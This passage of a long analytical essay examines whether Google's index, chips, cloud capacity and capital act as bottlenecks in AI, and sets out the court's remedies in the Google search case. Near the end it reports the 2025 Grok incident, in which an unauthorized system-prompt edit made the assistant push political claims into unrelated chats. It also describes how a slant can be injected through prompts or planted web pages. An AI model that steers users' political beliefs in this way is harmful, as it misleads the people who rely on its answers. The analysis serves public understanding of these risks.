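The third premise of the argument from search to AI is that a few companies control inputs such as chips and capital. A developer whose AI systems did most of its research would still need chips to run them and money to buy the chips. Control of these inputs could concentrate the industry even if defaults and user data did not.

### When an expensive input becomes a bottleneck

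An input is essential if nobody can make a competitive product without it. It becomes a bottleneck when one or a few companies control it and others can't buy a good enough substitute or build one soon enough to compete. Suppliers don't gain much power just because their input is essential. Bakers need flour, for example, but so many mills sell it that no single mill can decide who gets to bake.

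Many inputs are expensive without being bottlenecks. Almost no one can afford an input that costs $1 billion, but if several companies sell it, a challenger only needs to raise the money. If the input is a bottleneck, the challenger also needs the agreement of the input's owner, which may be a competitor with good reason to refuse.

Search engines and AI assistants both need an index of the web. Google has the best one and competes with most of the companies that want to use it, so the index may well be a bottleneck in AI as well as in search.

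### How an assistant uses a search index

A language model contains no information about events after its training data end. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the example of a model trained on data up to October 2024, which couldn't answer a question about Taylor Swift's 2025 engagement. Retraining takes weeks or months. Models are also less reliable on obscure facts than on common ones, and sometimes generate false answers that sound right.

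Developers deal with both problems through grounding, which means giving a model retrieved material on which to base its answer. If someone asks an assistant whether a small ferry is running on Sunday, the model turns the question into one or more search queries, which the assistant's software sends to a search engine. The search engine finds matching pages in its index, ranks them and sends back text. The software adds that text to the question, and the model writes an answer, often with links. A Microsoft witness testified that AI products treat search results as fact, so if the search engine returns last year's timetable, the assistant will probably give the wrong sailing times.

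Google grounds Gemini with an internal system called FastSearch. It ranks pages using signals from RankEmbed, the model that matches queries to pages by meaning. FastSearch retrieves fewer documents than Google's ordinary search engine, so it is faster but gives worse results. Google still uses it for Gemini, which suggests that a competitor doesn't need to match Google Search to ground a model well.

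Outside companies can't buy FastSearch directly, but they can pay for grounding through Vertex AI, a Google cloud service. They receive only information drawn from the search results, not the ranked results themselves, a limit Google says protects its intellectual property. The Gemini app also uses Vertex, but it gets parts of other search features that aren't available to outside customers, such as the Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things and the connections between them.

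Google agreed to supply Meta with search results for grounding but refused a partnership with OpenAI. Reuters reported from the hearing that OpenAI asked in July 2024 and that Google declined the next month, saying the arrangement would involve too many competitors. A company with no special control over an input would have less reason to turn away a customer as large as OpenAI.

### The last fifth of queries

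OpenAI had already found the quality of its outside search suppliers disappointing, so it started building its own index and ran into what people in the industry call the 80–20 problem. A well-funded company can fairly quickly build an index that answers about 80% of queries. The remaining 20% are rare queries whose answers may be on a single obscure page that a new search engine may not have found.

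The number of pages is part of the difficulty. A Google document describes removing duplicates to cut about 1 trillion web links to 100 billion before Google decides what to index. According to the US Department of Justice, Common Crawl, the best public collection of web pages available to AI developers, had about 3 billion documents in the release that Google used for comparison.

Publishers that block other companies' crawlers may still allow Google's because they depend on the visitors Google sends. An OpenAI witness also testified that Google could pay publishers "a lot more money," and the plaintiffs said some of Google's contracts stopped OpenAI from getting better terms than Google.

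Several small companies have nevertheless built an index. Within three years, Neeva could answer 60% of queries from its own index. Perplexity built one for $10 million, and its witness thought that enlarging it might improve quality only "somewhat." The plaintiffs complained, however, that Google had misrepresented what it took to build Perplexity's product. Brave, which makes a web browser, was serving all its results from its own index after about two years.

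These examples show that a company can answer queries without Google, but not that it can answer rare ones as well as Google does. Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo thought it "pretty clear" that people left his search engine for Google because of rare searches. Nick Turley, who leads the ChatGPT product, testified that OpenAI would have to rethink its strategy if it couldn't build an independent index within five years. OpenAI stood to receive Google's data if the plaintiffs won, so Turley had a reason to stress the difficulty. But five years is a long time in an industry where the leading models change every few months.

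Rare queries may matter even more to an assistant that runs several searches for one task. If a task takes three searches, and each independently has an 80% chance of finding what the assistant needs, all three succeed only 51% of the time. With a 95% chance per search, the figure is 86%. Rewording a failed search can improve the odds, but not if the needed page isn't in the index.

Eddy Cue of Apple thought the main thing holding AI companies back was the size of their search indexes. When Judge Mehta asked what it would take to challenge Google for the default in Safari, Cue said that no existing search engine could do it, but that companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity might if they had larger indexes. He said their language models were already as good as or better than most. Google had called Cue as a witness, but his answer supported both Google's claim that new competitors were coming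 and the plaintiffs' claim that those competitors needed help.

### Where AI companies get their search results

The companies that build assistants have found several ways to ground them. The latest arrangements on public record mostly date from 2025.

| Company | Main source of search results |
|---|---|
| Google | Its own index |
| Microsoft | Its own index, through Bing |
| Meta | Google, under a partnership |
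| OpenAI | Outside suppliers, and an index it is building |
| Anthropic | Brave, according to its published list of suppliers |
| Perplexity | Its own index |

In the United States, only Google, Microsoft and Brave have an index that can produce all of a search engine's results, according to a brief Brave filed with the court. All three sell results to others. An AI company that Google turns away can therefore buy from Microsoft or from Brave, which is small.

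Supply tightened in August 2025, when Microsoft closed the service through which most developers had bought Bing's results. It directed them to a grounding product inside its own cloud, much as Google does with Vertex. This gives Microsoft more control over how customers use the results and gives customers a reason to run their models on Microsoft's computers.

Some companies have used Google's search results without permission. In August 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had been using results from SerpApi, a company that copies them from Google's pages and resells them. Google sued SerpApi that December. If Google wins, it will be harder for other companies to use its results without permission.

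Google's index is probably a bottleneck for AI companies that want to answer current or obscure factual questions as well as Google can. It isn't a bottleneck for assistants in general, because people also use them to write, code and work on their own documents, which doesn't require a copy of the web. ChatGPT became the leading assistant without Google's help. But search should become more important if assistants start to handle shopping and travel, which depend on current prices and availability. Mehta ordered Google to share part of its index data with qualifying rivals, including AI companies, and to sell them search results.

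### Chips, data centers and electricity

Computing power was never a serious obstacle for a company such as Neeva. Large AI developers, by contrast, compete for chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and they use hundreds of thousands of them.

Estimates for 2025 generally put Nvidia's share of AI chips at around 80% or higher. That share alone gives the market a score of about 6,400 or more on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, where a score above 1,800 means a market is highly concentrated. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, which suggests it has the market power to charge high prices. Many AI researchers also write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which makes it harder to change supplier.

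But buyers do have alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. The alternatives are good enough to train some of the best models in the world, but two of the main ones belong to Google and Amazon, cloud companies that also build their own AI models.

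The supply chain has fewer suppliers further back. TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced chips, and it depends on ASML of the Netherlands, the only company that can make the machines that print the finest circuits. Both companies are bottlenecks, since no amount of money would produce a second TSMC within a few years. However, neither sells an AI assistant, so neither gains by keeping a particular developer out of the market. The greater danger is that the largest customers reserve most of the supply in advance and leave little for a newcomer to buy.

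Most developers rent at least some of their chips from cloud companies. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of the worldwide cloud market in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. These shares, with an allowance for smaller companies, give a concentration index of roughly 1,400 to 1,600, far below the figure for chips or general search. The market for very large groups of linked AI chips is smaller and may be more concentrated, though Oracle and newer companies such as CoreWeave also compete in it.

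Electricity is more of a costly input, though it can also delay a project. A single large data center can need a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, and a utility may take years to connect it to the grid. A rich developer can sometimes avoid the wait. Elon Musk's company xAI brought in gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis and had 100,000 Nvidia chips running there in 2024, little more than a year after the company was founded. Within months it had a model that competed with the best. No new search engine came close to Google that quickly, but few founders can raise money the way Musk can.

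### Why high fixed costs favor a few developers

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. It put the hardware and energy for GPT-4 at about $40 million, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost of developing the models it studied most closely, and electricity for only 2% to 6%.

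Spending on infrastructure is far higher, because the same data centers also run the finished models and serve cloud customers. Google planned to spend roughly $205 billion in 2026, nearly eight times what it paid for default placement in 2021. In 2020, Google estimated that reproducing the technical infrastructure behind its search engine would cost Apple about $20 billion, which is about as much as Google planned to spend every five weeks in 2026.

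The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) why costs like these could limit the number of developers. The cost of training a model, like the cost of building a search index, is spread over all its users, so the developer with the most customers pays the least per customer. A general-purpose model also serves many markets, so its developer can spread the cost further than a company that makes only, say, legal software. Korinek and Vipra describe competition among the leading developers as fierce but expect these economies of scale and scope to push the industry toward concentration.

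A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. The margin is what all customers together pay each year minus the cost of running the models for them. If developers share it equally, the market can support as many developers as the margin will cover.

| Industry's yearly margin | Yearly cost of staying at the frontier | Developers the market can support |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $10 billion | 6 |
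| $60 billion | $20 billion | 3 |
| $120 billion | $20 billion | 6 |
| $120 billion | $40 billion | 3 |

A bigger market doesn't necessarily support more developers. If the margin doubles, each developer has a reason to spend more on its next model to win a larger share, so the cost of keeping up can rise as fast as the market does. Price competition further reduces the number of developers the market can support, because six developers undercutting one another have less margin to divide than three. Even so, more than one company remains in each of these examples.

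Some forces also favor smaller companies. An extra conversation costs more to handle than an extra search, so growth doesn't lower a developer's average cost as much as it lowered Google's. Followers can also reach a given level of ability much more cheaply than the leaders did. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

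By a rough estimate, a follower might be able to match last year's best model for about 15% of the cost of this year's. Epoch AI found in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, reaching the same level costs about 35% as much after a year. If frontier costs also grow 2.4 times a year, last year's best model cost 42% as much as this year's, and 35% of that is about 15%. The true figure could be much higher or lower, since the halving time is uncertain and followers may not know all of the leaders' methods.

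High costs are therefore likely to keep the number of frontier developers small, while leaving room for many companies a year or so behind. That lag may hardly matter to someone who wants a cheap assistant, but the companies behind do less to ease concerns about who controls the most capable systems.

### Suppliers that own part of their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic became frontier developers without owning a large cloud business, so a company doesn't have to own its computing power to compete. But both took large investments from companies that sell it. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by the 2023 liability trial. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google had invested about $3 billion in it.

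Federal Trade Commission staff examined these three partnerships in a January 2025 study. The cloud companies received shares in the developers' equity or revenue, along with varying rights to be consulted, to exercise some control, or to deal exclusively. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud services, so in effect they paid for some of their computing power with these shares.

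The staff's main concerns were that the deals could make chips and skilled engineers harder for other developers to get, make it costly for a developer to change cloud provider, and give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information about a firm that competes with its own AI products. The study didn't find that the partnerships had broken the law, and it didn't measure whether they had harmed other developers.

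The partnerships have since become less exclusive. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing purchases as part of a restructuring that left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and days later it signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon. In November, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Nvidia had also announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and it owned stakes in xAI and the French developer Mistral.

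OpenAI and Anthropic can now make several suppliers compete for their business, which weakens the case that any one supplier is a bottleneck. But the suppliers increasingly own stakes in more than one developer, and newcomers without such backing may be the last to get chips. These investments also make demand harder to judge, because some of the money developers spend on chips and cloud services comes from the companies that sell them.

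Owning part of a competitor can weaken the incentive to compete with it. The New York Times reported in March 2025, citing court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. Suppose winning a customer from Anthropic would shift $100 of profit from Anthropic to Google. Google's stake would lose $14 in value, so it would still want the customer, but its net gain would be $86. The incentive would be weaker still if Google also lost the money Anthropic would have paid it for computing power to serve that customer.

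### The attempt to reach Google's AI investments

In November 2024 the plaintiffs in the search case proposed that Google be required to sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected in February 2025, telling the court that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and Microsoft, according to VOA. A note by the law firm Mintz (2025) quotes Anthropic's argument that weakening a smaller company would strengthen its much larger rivals, "creating the very injury to competition" that the plaintiffs wanted to cure.

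Anthropic was defending its own funding, but its point was fair. Forcing Google to sell its stake would have removed Google's influence, and it might also have lowered the value of Anthropic's shares when the company needed to raise more money for chips.

The plaintiffs dropped the demand on March 7, 2025. In a revised proposal, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) asked instead for advance notice of future investments. It said evidence gathered for the remedies hearing showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space." Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) reported that the rest of the proposal, including the sale of Chrome, was largely unchanged.

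The new proposal would have required Google to notify the plaintiffs before buying any interest in, or partnering with, a search competitor or a company that controlled a generative AI product. Google would then have had to wait 30 days after supplying all the information requested. Federal law already requires notice of many large deals, with a minimum size of $126.4 million in 2025, so the proposal would mainly have added smaller ones. Notice would have given the plaintiffs time to ask a court to block a deal, but would not have blocked one by itself.

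Google argued that even this could hold back AI development. The plaintiffs replied by citing testimony from Google's own economist, Lorin Hitt, that several companies offered cloud services and that AI developers had plenty of capital. If so, a short delay to Google's investments would do little harm. The reply was effective but awkward for anyone who thinks money and cloud capacity are bottlenecks, because it relied on developers being able to get both without Google.

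Hitt was describing the spring of 2025 and said only that capital seemed plentiful "at the moment." If investors became more cautious, Google could keep spending for much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic because of its search business, which had revenue of more than $198 billion in 2024.

Mehta refused the notice requirement in September 2025. The plaintiffs had called it a way to stop Google from evading the judgment, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Post-Trial Brief* (2025) had urged him to let AI "rise or fall outside the shadow of Google's search monopoly." But he had found Google liable for its distribution contracts, and acquisitions and joint ventures had played no part in that finding. He followed the court in the Microsoft case, which had rejected a broader reporting requirement in 2002 because it was so remote from Microsoft's wrongdoing. Google could therefore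 keep its stake in Anthropic, buy more of the company and keep renting it computing power without giving the plaintiffs more notice than merger law already required.

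## What the court ordered, and how generative AI changed the remedy

Mehta judged every proposed remedy, including the investment notices, by how well it fit the violation and what evidence supported it. Generative AI led him to extend parts of the order to Google's Gemini app and to competing AI companies, but investment in those companies also helped persuade him to let Google keep paying for default placement.

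### What a remedy is for

An antitrust remedy is meant to end the unlawful conduct, deny the company the "fruits" of that conduct, and reopen the market to competition, not to punish the company or help a particular competitor. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google's contracts had given it three fruits: freedom from serious competition, extra user data, and extra revenue. Google argued that the court had to calculate how much data and revenue came from the contracts, but Mehta found no precedent requiring this.

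Behavioral remedies regulate a company's conduct, while structural remedies require it to sell or separate part of its business. Before ordering a structural remedy, a court needs "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the company's conduct and its monopoly. By contrast, to hold Google liable, Mehta only had to infer that its contracts were reasonably capable of contributing significantly to its monopoly, a standard the D.C. Circuit has called "rather edentulous," or toothless.

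Google argued that the plaintiffs could get nothing beyond a ban on the contracts unless they proved that it would have lost its monopoly without them. Judge Mehta disagreed. Even Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, said that nobody could specify exactly what the market would have looked like without the contracts. Following the Microsoft case, Mehta required stronger evidence of causation for more drastic remedies. He found the evidence strong enough to make Google share data but too weak to make it sell Chrome.

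### One-year contracts without exclusivity

Google proposed its own ban on exclusive contracts, and Mehta accepted most of it. Google can no longer require phone makers to install Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini to get the Play Store. It may pay for the placement of any of these products, but it can't make payment for one depend on the placement of another. It also can't stop partners from carrying a competing search engine, browser or AI product alongside its own.

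Google's draft let browser developers change their default every year but gave no such right to phone makers and carriers. Mehta applied the one-year limit to them too, because long contracts had helped keep competitors out.

Motorola can now use Google's search widget on one phone and a competitor's on another without losing Google's payments for the first. Apple can keep Google as Safari's usual default and choose a different search engine for private browsing. A smaller company that can't afford to bid for all of Apple's business can now bid for part of it.

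But Google can outbid competitors for these smaller deals too, and Mehta expected most partners to keep it as their main default. Microsoft believed AI had helped Bing match Google's quality on desktop computers, yet no new distributor had made Bing its default. Mehta concluded that a ban on exclusive contracts would not be enough, because Google would still have the data and revenue those contracts had helped it gain.

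### The data Google must share

Google must share some of its data with rivals, including AI companies, that meet certain conditions ("Qualified Competitors"). Each receives a single snapshot of information about the pages in Google's search index and pays only Google's cost of supplying it.

The snapshot gives each page's identifier and web address, any duplicates, and the dates when Google first saw the page and last crawled it. It also includes a spam score and information that helps identify pages suited to phones. It leaves out the pages' contents, so a competitor still has to copy, organize and rank the pages.

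Mehta also did not require Google to share its scores for page quality and popularity. The quality scores came mostly from Google's engineering, and the plaintiffs had not shown how much the popularity scores depended on user data. He refused to make Google share its Knowledge Graph because the database came mainly from sources other than users' searches.

Google must also share two sets of user data. One is the data behind Glue, a system that records queries, the results people saw, and what they did next. This data includes the 13 months of clicks that Google uses in NavBoost. The other set is the click and query data used to train RankEmbed. Competitors receive both sets at least twice because old clicks become less useful. Mehta planned to set a maximum number of times after taking technical advice.

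Even without names, these records can identify people. If someone in a small town searches for a rare disease, a neighbor might guess who it was. Privacy experts for both sides agreed that Google could share some data safely if it took precautions, such as adding random errors or removing unusual queries. But unusual queries are often the ones small search engines need most. When Google shared search data under Europe's digital markets law, its privacy filters removed 99% of the queries. Similar filters could make the American order much less useful than the list of datasets suggests.

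### The worry about free riding

Murphy argued that if competitors could keep benefiting from Google's work, Google would invest less and competitors would do less work of their own. The plaintiffs' economist, Tasneem Chipty, agreed that free riding was a risk. But she expected better competitors to give Google more reason to improve, and thought they would still need products that differed from Google's to attract users and win placement on phones. Mehta added that Google still had its search advertising business to protect and had strong reason not to fall behind in AI.

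Google also feared that a competitor could use Google's click data to train a language model that copied its ranking of web pages. But Google's computer science expert, James Allan, testified only that the data could help competitors improve, which was the purpose of the remedy, and not that they could become as good as Google.

The limits on sharing address most of the free-riding objection. Google keeps its ranking models and mainly gives up records of what users did, which a small company can't recreate by hiring better engineers. But the limits also weaken the remedy. A snapshot of the web soon goes out of date, and competitors will usually have older click data than Google, which makes it harder for them to catch up.

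### Buying search results from Google

A new search engine or AI assistant needs good answers while it builds its own index, since people may not come back after a bad first experience. Mehta therefore ordered Google to sell its search results to Qualified Competitors under five-year licenses, an arrangement known as syndication. Google was free to refuse OpenAI's request for a partnership in 2024, but it must supply these results if OpenAI qualifies.

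The plaintiffs wanted ten-year licenses to Google's search results, priced at no more than the cost of answering each extra query. Brave, which sells results from its own index, warned that this would ruin the market for companies like itself. It said it could not compete if Google had to sell its results at cost, and that new companies could survive for years by putting their own brand on those results. Mehta agreed and allowed Google to charge Qualified Competitors ordinary commercial prices, provided it offers them terms as good as those its other customers get.

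He also limited a Qualified Competitor to buying results for 40% of its queries in the first year, and the limit would fall in later years. He considered lowering it by eight percentage points a year but left the schedule to be decided later. On that schedule, a company whose own index could answer 80% of its queries could buy results for the rest from Google for three years. In the fourth year, the limit would be 16%, leaving 4% of its queries without a good answer from either source.

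Google doesn't have to sell AI companies FastSearch, the faster service it uses to ground Gemini. Mehta reasoned that Google did not sell FastSearch results directly to anyone and that the results would not help search engines improve. The plaintiffs also had not asked him to require Google to give competitors access to Vertex, the cloud service through which it sells grounding.

Google must also supply Qualified Competitors with search text ads for five years, so they can earn money before they have their own advertisers. It must publicly disclose important changes to its ad auctions, because it had used small, mostly unannounced changes to raise prices.

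### Who qualifies and who enforces the order

To become a Qualified Competitor, a company must meet data security standards, agree to audits, have a credible plan to compete with Google in search or search text ads, and pose no risk to US national security. The national security condition could exclude some Chinese AI developers.

Google wanted companies to prove every year that they still qualified. The plaintiffs called this "unnecessary red tape" and preferred to audit companies that looked suspicious. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sided with Google, reasoning that an audit might come only after a company had misused people's data.

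The plaintiffs enforce the judgment with help from a technical committee, which advises on who qualifies, how to protect users' privacy, and how quickly to reduce the syndication limit. Mehta approved a five-member committee in his September opinion. The federal government, the states and Google would each choose one member, and those three would choose the other two. Google wanted an equal say, but Mehta replied that the committee was meant to help the government enforce the order, not to act as a neutral judge. The judgment lasts six years, so it should expire around the start of 2032.

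### What the plaintiffs did not get

Mehta refused many of the plaintiffs' requests, including the ones that would have changed Google most.

| Request | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome | Poor fit with the violation, and too little proof of causation |
| Sale of Android if competition did not improve within five years | No evidence about whether a sale was feasible or what it would do |
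| Ban on payments for distribution | Likely harm to Google's partners and consumers |
| Choice screens | Courts should not design products, and the effect would be small |
| More control for publishers over Google's use of their pages | Unrelated to the violation, and no publisher testified |
| Ban on favoring Google's own products | No legal or factual basis |
| Public education campaign | Unrelated to the contracts, with no clear budget |

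The argument for selling Chrome was that a new owner could offer the browser's default search position to Google's competitors. Chipty estimated that this would shift 7% of the market away from Google. But Google had built Chrome itself, and the unlawful contracts concerned other companies' products. Also, more than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and the case covered only the American market.

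Chrome also relies on Google's systems for services such as sign-in and security, so Mehta expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky." Even Chipty agreed that the possible sale of Android "seemed to go too far."

The court also refused the plaintiffs' request to stop Google from using Android to favor its own AI products, for example by preventing competitors' products from working with Android's AICore component. Though less prominent than some of the others, this refusal could matter more for AI assistants. The order lets Samsung install another company's assistant without losing its payments from Google, but it doesn't ensure that the assistant will be able to do everything Gemini can do on Android.

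### Why a search judgment covers AI

Google accepted that the court could restrict its contracts for Gemini and Google Assistant. A court may forbid conduct of the same kind as the violation, and Mehta did not want Google to use "the same anticompetitive playbook" to distribute its AI products. The main legal dispute was whether AI companies could also receive Google's data and search results, even though Google had not broken the law in an AI market.

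The Microsoft case offered a precedent. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly by obstructing Netscape's web browser and the programming technology Java. Both were middleware, software on which programmers could build applications that ran on different operating systems. If enough applications worked this way, people would have less reason to buy Windows.

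A trial judge had ordered Microsoft to split in two, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the order because he had neither heard evidence on remedies nor adequately explained his decision. In 2002 a different judge made Microsoft share technical information so that other companies' software could work with Windows. Microsoft objected when she included server software, which had not been the focus of the original case. She ruled that the remedy could cover newer technology if it worked similarly to middleware and had a reasonable chance of weakening Microsoft's hold on the market. The D.C. Circuit upheld her order in 2004.

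Mehta found that AI assistants met a similar test because they answer many of the questions people would otherwise ask a search engine. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of AI chatbots, and that Apple expected to offer AI search options in the browser within a year. In the liability case, by contrast, Mehta had refused to treat Branch Metrics as a threatened competitor because the company itself said its app-searching software did not overlap with web search.

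The precedent is narrow. The 2002 order covered servers because they could help challenge Windows, not because Microsoft might monopolize servers too. Similarly, Mehta gave AI companies access to Google's data because they might challenge its search engine. His reasoning would not support sharing that data with an AI company whose products had nothing to do with search.

### The December dispute over what counts as AI

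After the September opinion, Google and the plaintiffs still disagreed about which AI products the judgment should cover. Google proposed separate definitions for particular products, including one limited to "a user-facing mobile software application." Mehta thought these were too narrow, because Google might release an AI product that fit none of them and then make exclusive deals for it.

The plaintiffs' definition, by contrast, was too broad. It covered any product that used generative AI, so it would have included features in Google Photos and Gmail that had nothing to do with search. Mehta started with their definition but added a condition from Google's, that one of the product's main functions must be answering questions on many different subjects from publicly available information.

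The compromise covers future products as well as today's Gemini app. It would probably cover a general-purpose assistant on a phone, in a browser or on another device, but not a tool that only writes computer code. That would leave out some of the AI products that businesses are most willing to pay for.

### Why Google may still pay to be the default

Mehta agreed that a payment ban could make the search market more competitive. Chipty estimated that it could shift 31% of queries to Google's competitors, more than four times as much as selling Chrome, though Mehta found her estimate too speculative. His argument against the ban had six steps:

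1. If Google stopped paying, its partners would have to keep it as the default for free or accept money from a search engine their customers liked less.
2. Partners that kept Google would save it billions of dollars without increasing competition.
3. Partners that switched would earn less than before, because some users would return to Google and other bidders would no longer have to compete with it.
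4. With less income, partners might raise prices, improve their products more slowly, or even close.
5. These harms were a serious risk, while the benefits of more competition were uncertain and might take years to appear.
6. AI companies now had enough money and good enough technology that payments might no longer keep competitors out.

Cue's testimony supported the first two steps. He said Google was still the best search engine for Apple's customers, so Apple would probably keep it even without the payments. But he acknowledged that the payments also gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine. Under a ban, Google might save a lot of money at first and then face a much stronger competitor, which is one reason the plaintiffs wanted the ban.

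The evidence for the third and fourth steps came largely from companies that received the payments. Mozilla feared that losing the money could "put Firefox out of business." This was the most serious warning, because Mozilla gets most of its income from Google. Samsung said it might have to raise prices or remove features, and carriers said the money helped them make Android phones cheaper. Apple said only that it would be able to do less.

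Some of these benefits came at the expense of advertisers, whom Google had charged monopoly prices. Harm to Apple seems a weaker reason for leaving a monopoly in place than harm to Mozilla. A narrower ban might have protected small browser developers, though it would still have affected phone makers and carriers. Mehta did mention the option of letting Google pay partners to carry its search engine but not to make it the default. He had too little evidence to decide whether this would work.

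Chipty accepted that a ban might hurt consumers in the short term and could not say how soon the benefits would arrive. Mehta also relied on the simulation in which making Bing the default in every browser left people worse off. That result supports caution, but it can't be added to the harm from partners keeping Google without being paid, because people whose browsers keep Google haven't been switched to Bing.

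AI mattered most when Judge Mehta chose the remedy. Before the liability ruling, investors had mostly avoided search, but by 2025 companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI products that could compete with it. This gave Mehta "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors for distribution." He also thought competition in AI was a reason to be careful about putting Google at a disadvantage.

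This hope has some basis, because a well-funded AI company can pay more for a default position than it expects to earn at first, which Neeva could not afford to do. But the company also needs that money for chips and researchers, while Google can draw on an established advertising business. The order gives competing assistants the right to appear on the same phone, but Google can still pay for Gemini to have the best position, as long as the deals aren't exclusive or tied to its other products.

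Mehta recognized that continued payments might weaken his other remedies and said he would reconsider a ban on them if competition did not improve. Waiting is reasonable when the evidence is uncertain, but it gives Google more time to benefit from the payments.

### The appeals and the delay in carrying out the order

In July 2026 government enforcers asked the D.C. Circuit to uphold the liability ruling but reverse Mehta's decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states complain that Google can use its gains from the old contracts to buy new defaults, Law360 reports. Their complaint is strong because Mehta himself counted revenue among the fruits of the violation. Helping competitors sell ads may eventually reduce that revenue, but it doesn't stop Google from spending the money it already has.

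Google wants the court to throw out the entire liability ruling and says its argument about competition on the merits "disposes of this case," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google wins completely, the AI provisions will disappear along with the rest of the judgment. The enforcers' appeal on payments is probably harder to win, because trial judges have a lot of discretion over remedies.

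The order is also taking a long time to carry out. Law360 reports that almost eleven months after Mehta entered the judgment, the two sides were still arguing over what it required. It is unclear whether any competitor has received data yet, but such a late dispute suggests that sharing had barely started, if at all. Meanwhile, AI companies have had to build their products without knowing when Google's data will arrive or how useful it will be.

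### The second refusal to break up Google

The government seemed to have a better chance of winning a breakup in the advertising technology case. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had monopolized two kinds of software that websites use to sell ads and had unlawfully tied them together. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell products that, unlike Chrome, were directly involved in the violation.

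Brinkema still refused to order a sale in September 2026, and Law360 reports that the decision was "not a close call." She instead ordered Google to open up its ad placement technology, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The Justice Department praised that order but did not rule out appealing her refusal to break up the business.

Google has filed its own appeal and wants to pause a related trial in New York. Gannett, the Daily Mail and other publishers oppose the pause, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

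Mehta had rejected the sale of Chrome partly because Google's ownership of the browser was not part of the violation. Brinkema's decision shows that the government can fail to win a breakup even when the business it wants sold was part of the violation. Observers told Law360 that her ruling showed how hard it is to break up large technology companies, with monopolization trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

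## Influence over information when AI systems give the answers

The remedies in Google's search and advertising cases affect which companies can reach customers and on what terms, but they don't address the information people get from Google's products. AI-mediated influence is the ability to shape what many people learn, believe or choose through an AI system's answers. A company can have a lot of this influence without market power.

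If 90% of people used one AI assistant, its developer could overcharge them while keeping the assistant's answers about politics carefully balanced. The developer would have great market power without steering what anyone believes, though it could start doing so at any time.

Suppose only 5% of voters use a particular assistant in a state where 4 million people vote and one candidate leads by 20,000 votes. The assistant's developer could change the winner by persuading a little over 10,000 of its 200,000 users to switch from the leading candidate to the runner-up. Yet the developer would have no market power, because users who disliked a price increase could move to a larger competitor. Experiments would have to test whether an assistant could persuade one user in 20.

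### From a page of links to one answer

Someone who searches for a proposed rent control law gets a page of links, perhaps to a newspaper, a landlords' association and a tenants' union. The search engine ranks the links, which affects what people read, but the source names give readers some idea of who is making each argument. An AI assistant selects the sources, leaves some information out, and writes a single answer.

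An AI answer may cite its sources, but people rarely open them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that Google users clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. Those who click can check whether the source supports the claim, but they can't see which pages the system retrieved but didn't use.

A slant can enter an answer through the text a developer trains the model on, the people who rate the model's answers, or the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. It can also come from retrieved web pages, and some companies and campaigns now write pages for assistants to find. Advertising is a further risk because a payment could affect which product or argument an assistant mentions in its answer, whereas a search ad appears in its own labeled space.

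An AI-written answer, however, doesn't have to narrow what people read. In late 2024 The Washington Post ran a randomized test on 37,561 readers who searched its site. Some saw only ordinary results, while others also saw an AI answer that cited up to five articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that the AI answers made readers' collective attention more diverse. But both groups chose among one newspaper's articles, so the test can't show what happens when an assistant chooses among publishers.

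### A changed instruction in Grok

In May 2025 xAI's assistant, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing its prompts.

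A single edit, with no retraining, changed the political answers of a widely used assistant. People noticed almost at once because the assistant made claims that had nothing to do with their questions. A developer that wanted to persuade people would presumably be more careful, so the episode is poor evidence of how well a subtle instruction would work.

### The search-ranking experiments of 2015

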